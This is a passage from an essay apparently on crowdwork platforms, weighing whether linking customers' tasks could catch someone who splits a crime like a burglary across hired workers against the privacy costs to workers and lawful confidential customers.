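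Zittrain also briefly mentions that workers might be able to know and contact their colleagues. This may be the most promising idea against an initiator who lies. If the burglar had told each of the three strangers in the burglary a different cover story, they would have found out as soon as they talked. But they would have needed to know that the others existed, and a site like Turkopticon, which covered one platform, would not have helped if the burglar had used three.

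### Privacy and lawful secrets

Every measure that links tasks also reveals information about innocent people. Amazon designed Mechanical Turk to be anonymous, but Caverlee cites research showing that it used the same identifier for a worker as the rest of Amazon did. Anyone who had the identifier could look for the worker's public profile and perhaps find a real name. An identifier designed to follow customers or agents across platforms would create the same risk.

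Many lawful customers split up their work because it is confidential. A company may not want competitors to know where it plans to open a shop, and a journalist may send several people to photograph a politician's properties. A lawyer checking a witness's story might order many of the same errands as a stalker. These customers would be among the most likely to match a pattern of unusual tasks about one person or place, and some would have a duty not to explain.

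Zittrain worried that workers would be constantly monitored, and that people they had never met might judge them by a statistical score with no reason attached. Customers could end up in the same position. A customer who is told only that their tasks give them a 9% chance of being dangerous has no way to answer the accusation. A platform that acts on such a score should at least tell the customer which tasks caused concern and have a person consider the reply.

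Linking tasks is easiest to justify within a single platform, which already holds the records and can ask a question or briefly delay a task. A permanent identity shared by every platform is much harder to justify because these plans seem to be rare. Platforms could instead keep their records for a limited time and let the police search them with a court's permission after a crime.

The odds of identifying the burglar are far better after the burglary. Suppose that eleven customers had bought work on the burgled street in the past month, and the police had good reason to think that one of them was the burglar. The starting odds for each customer would be 1 to 10 instead of 1 in a million. If one of them had also bought two other tasks, each ten times more likely to come from a burglar than from another customer, the odds for that person would rise to 10 to 1. The search would affect eleven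 people instead of ten million, but it would come too late to prevent the theft.
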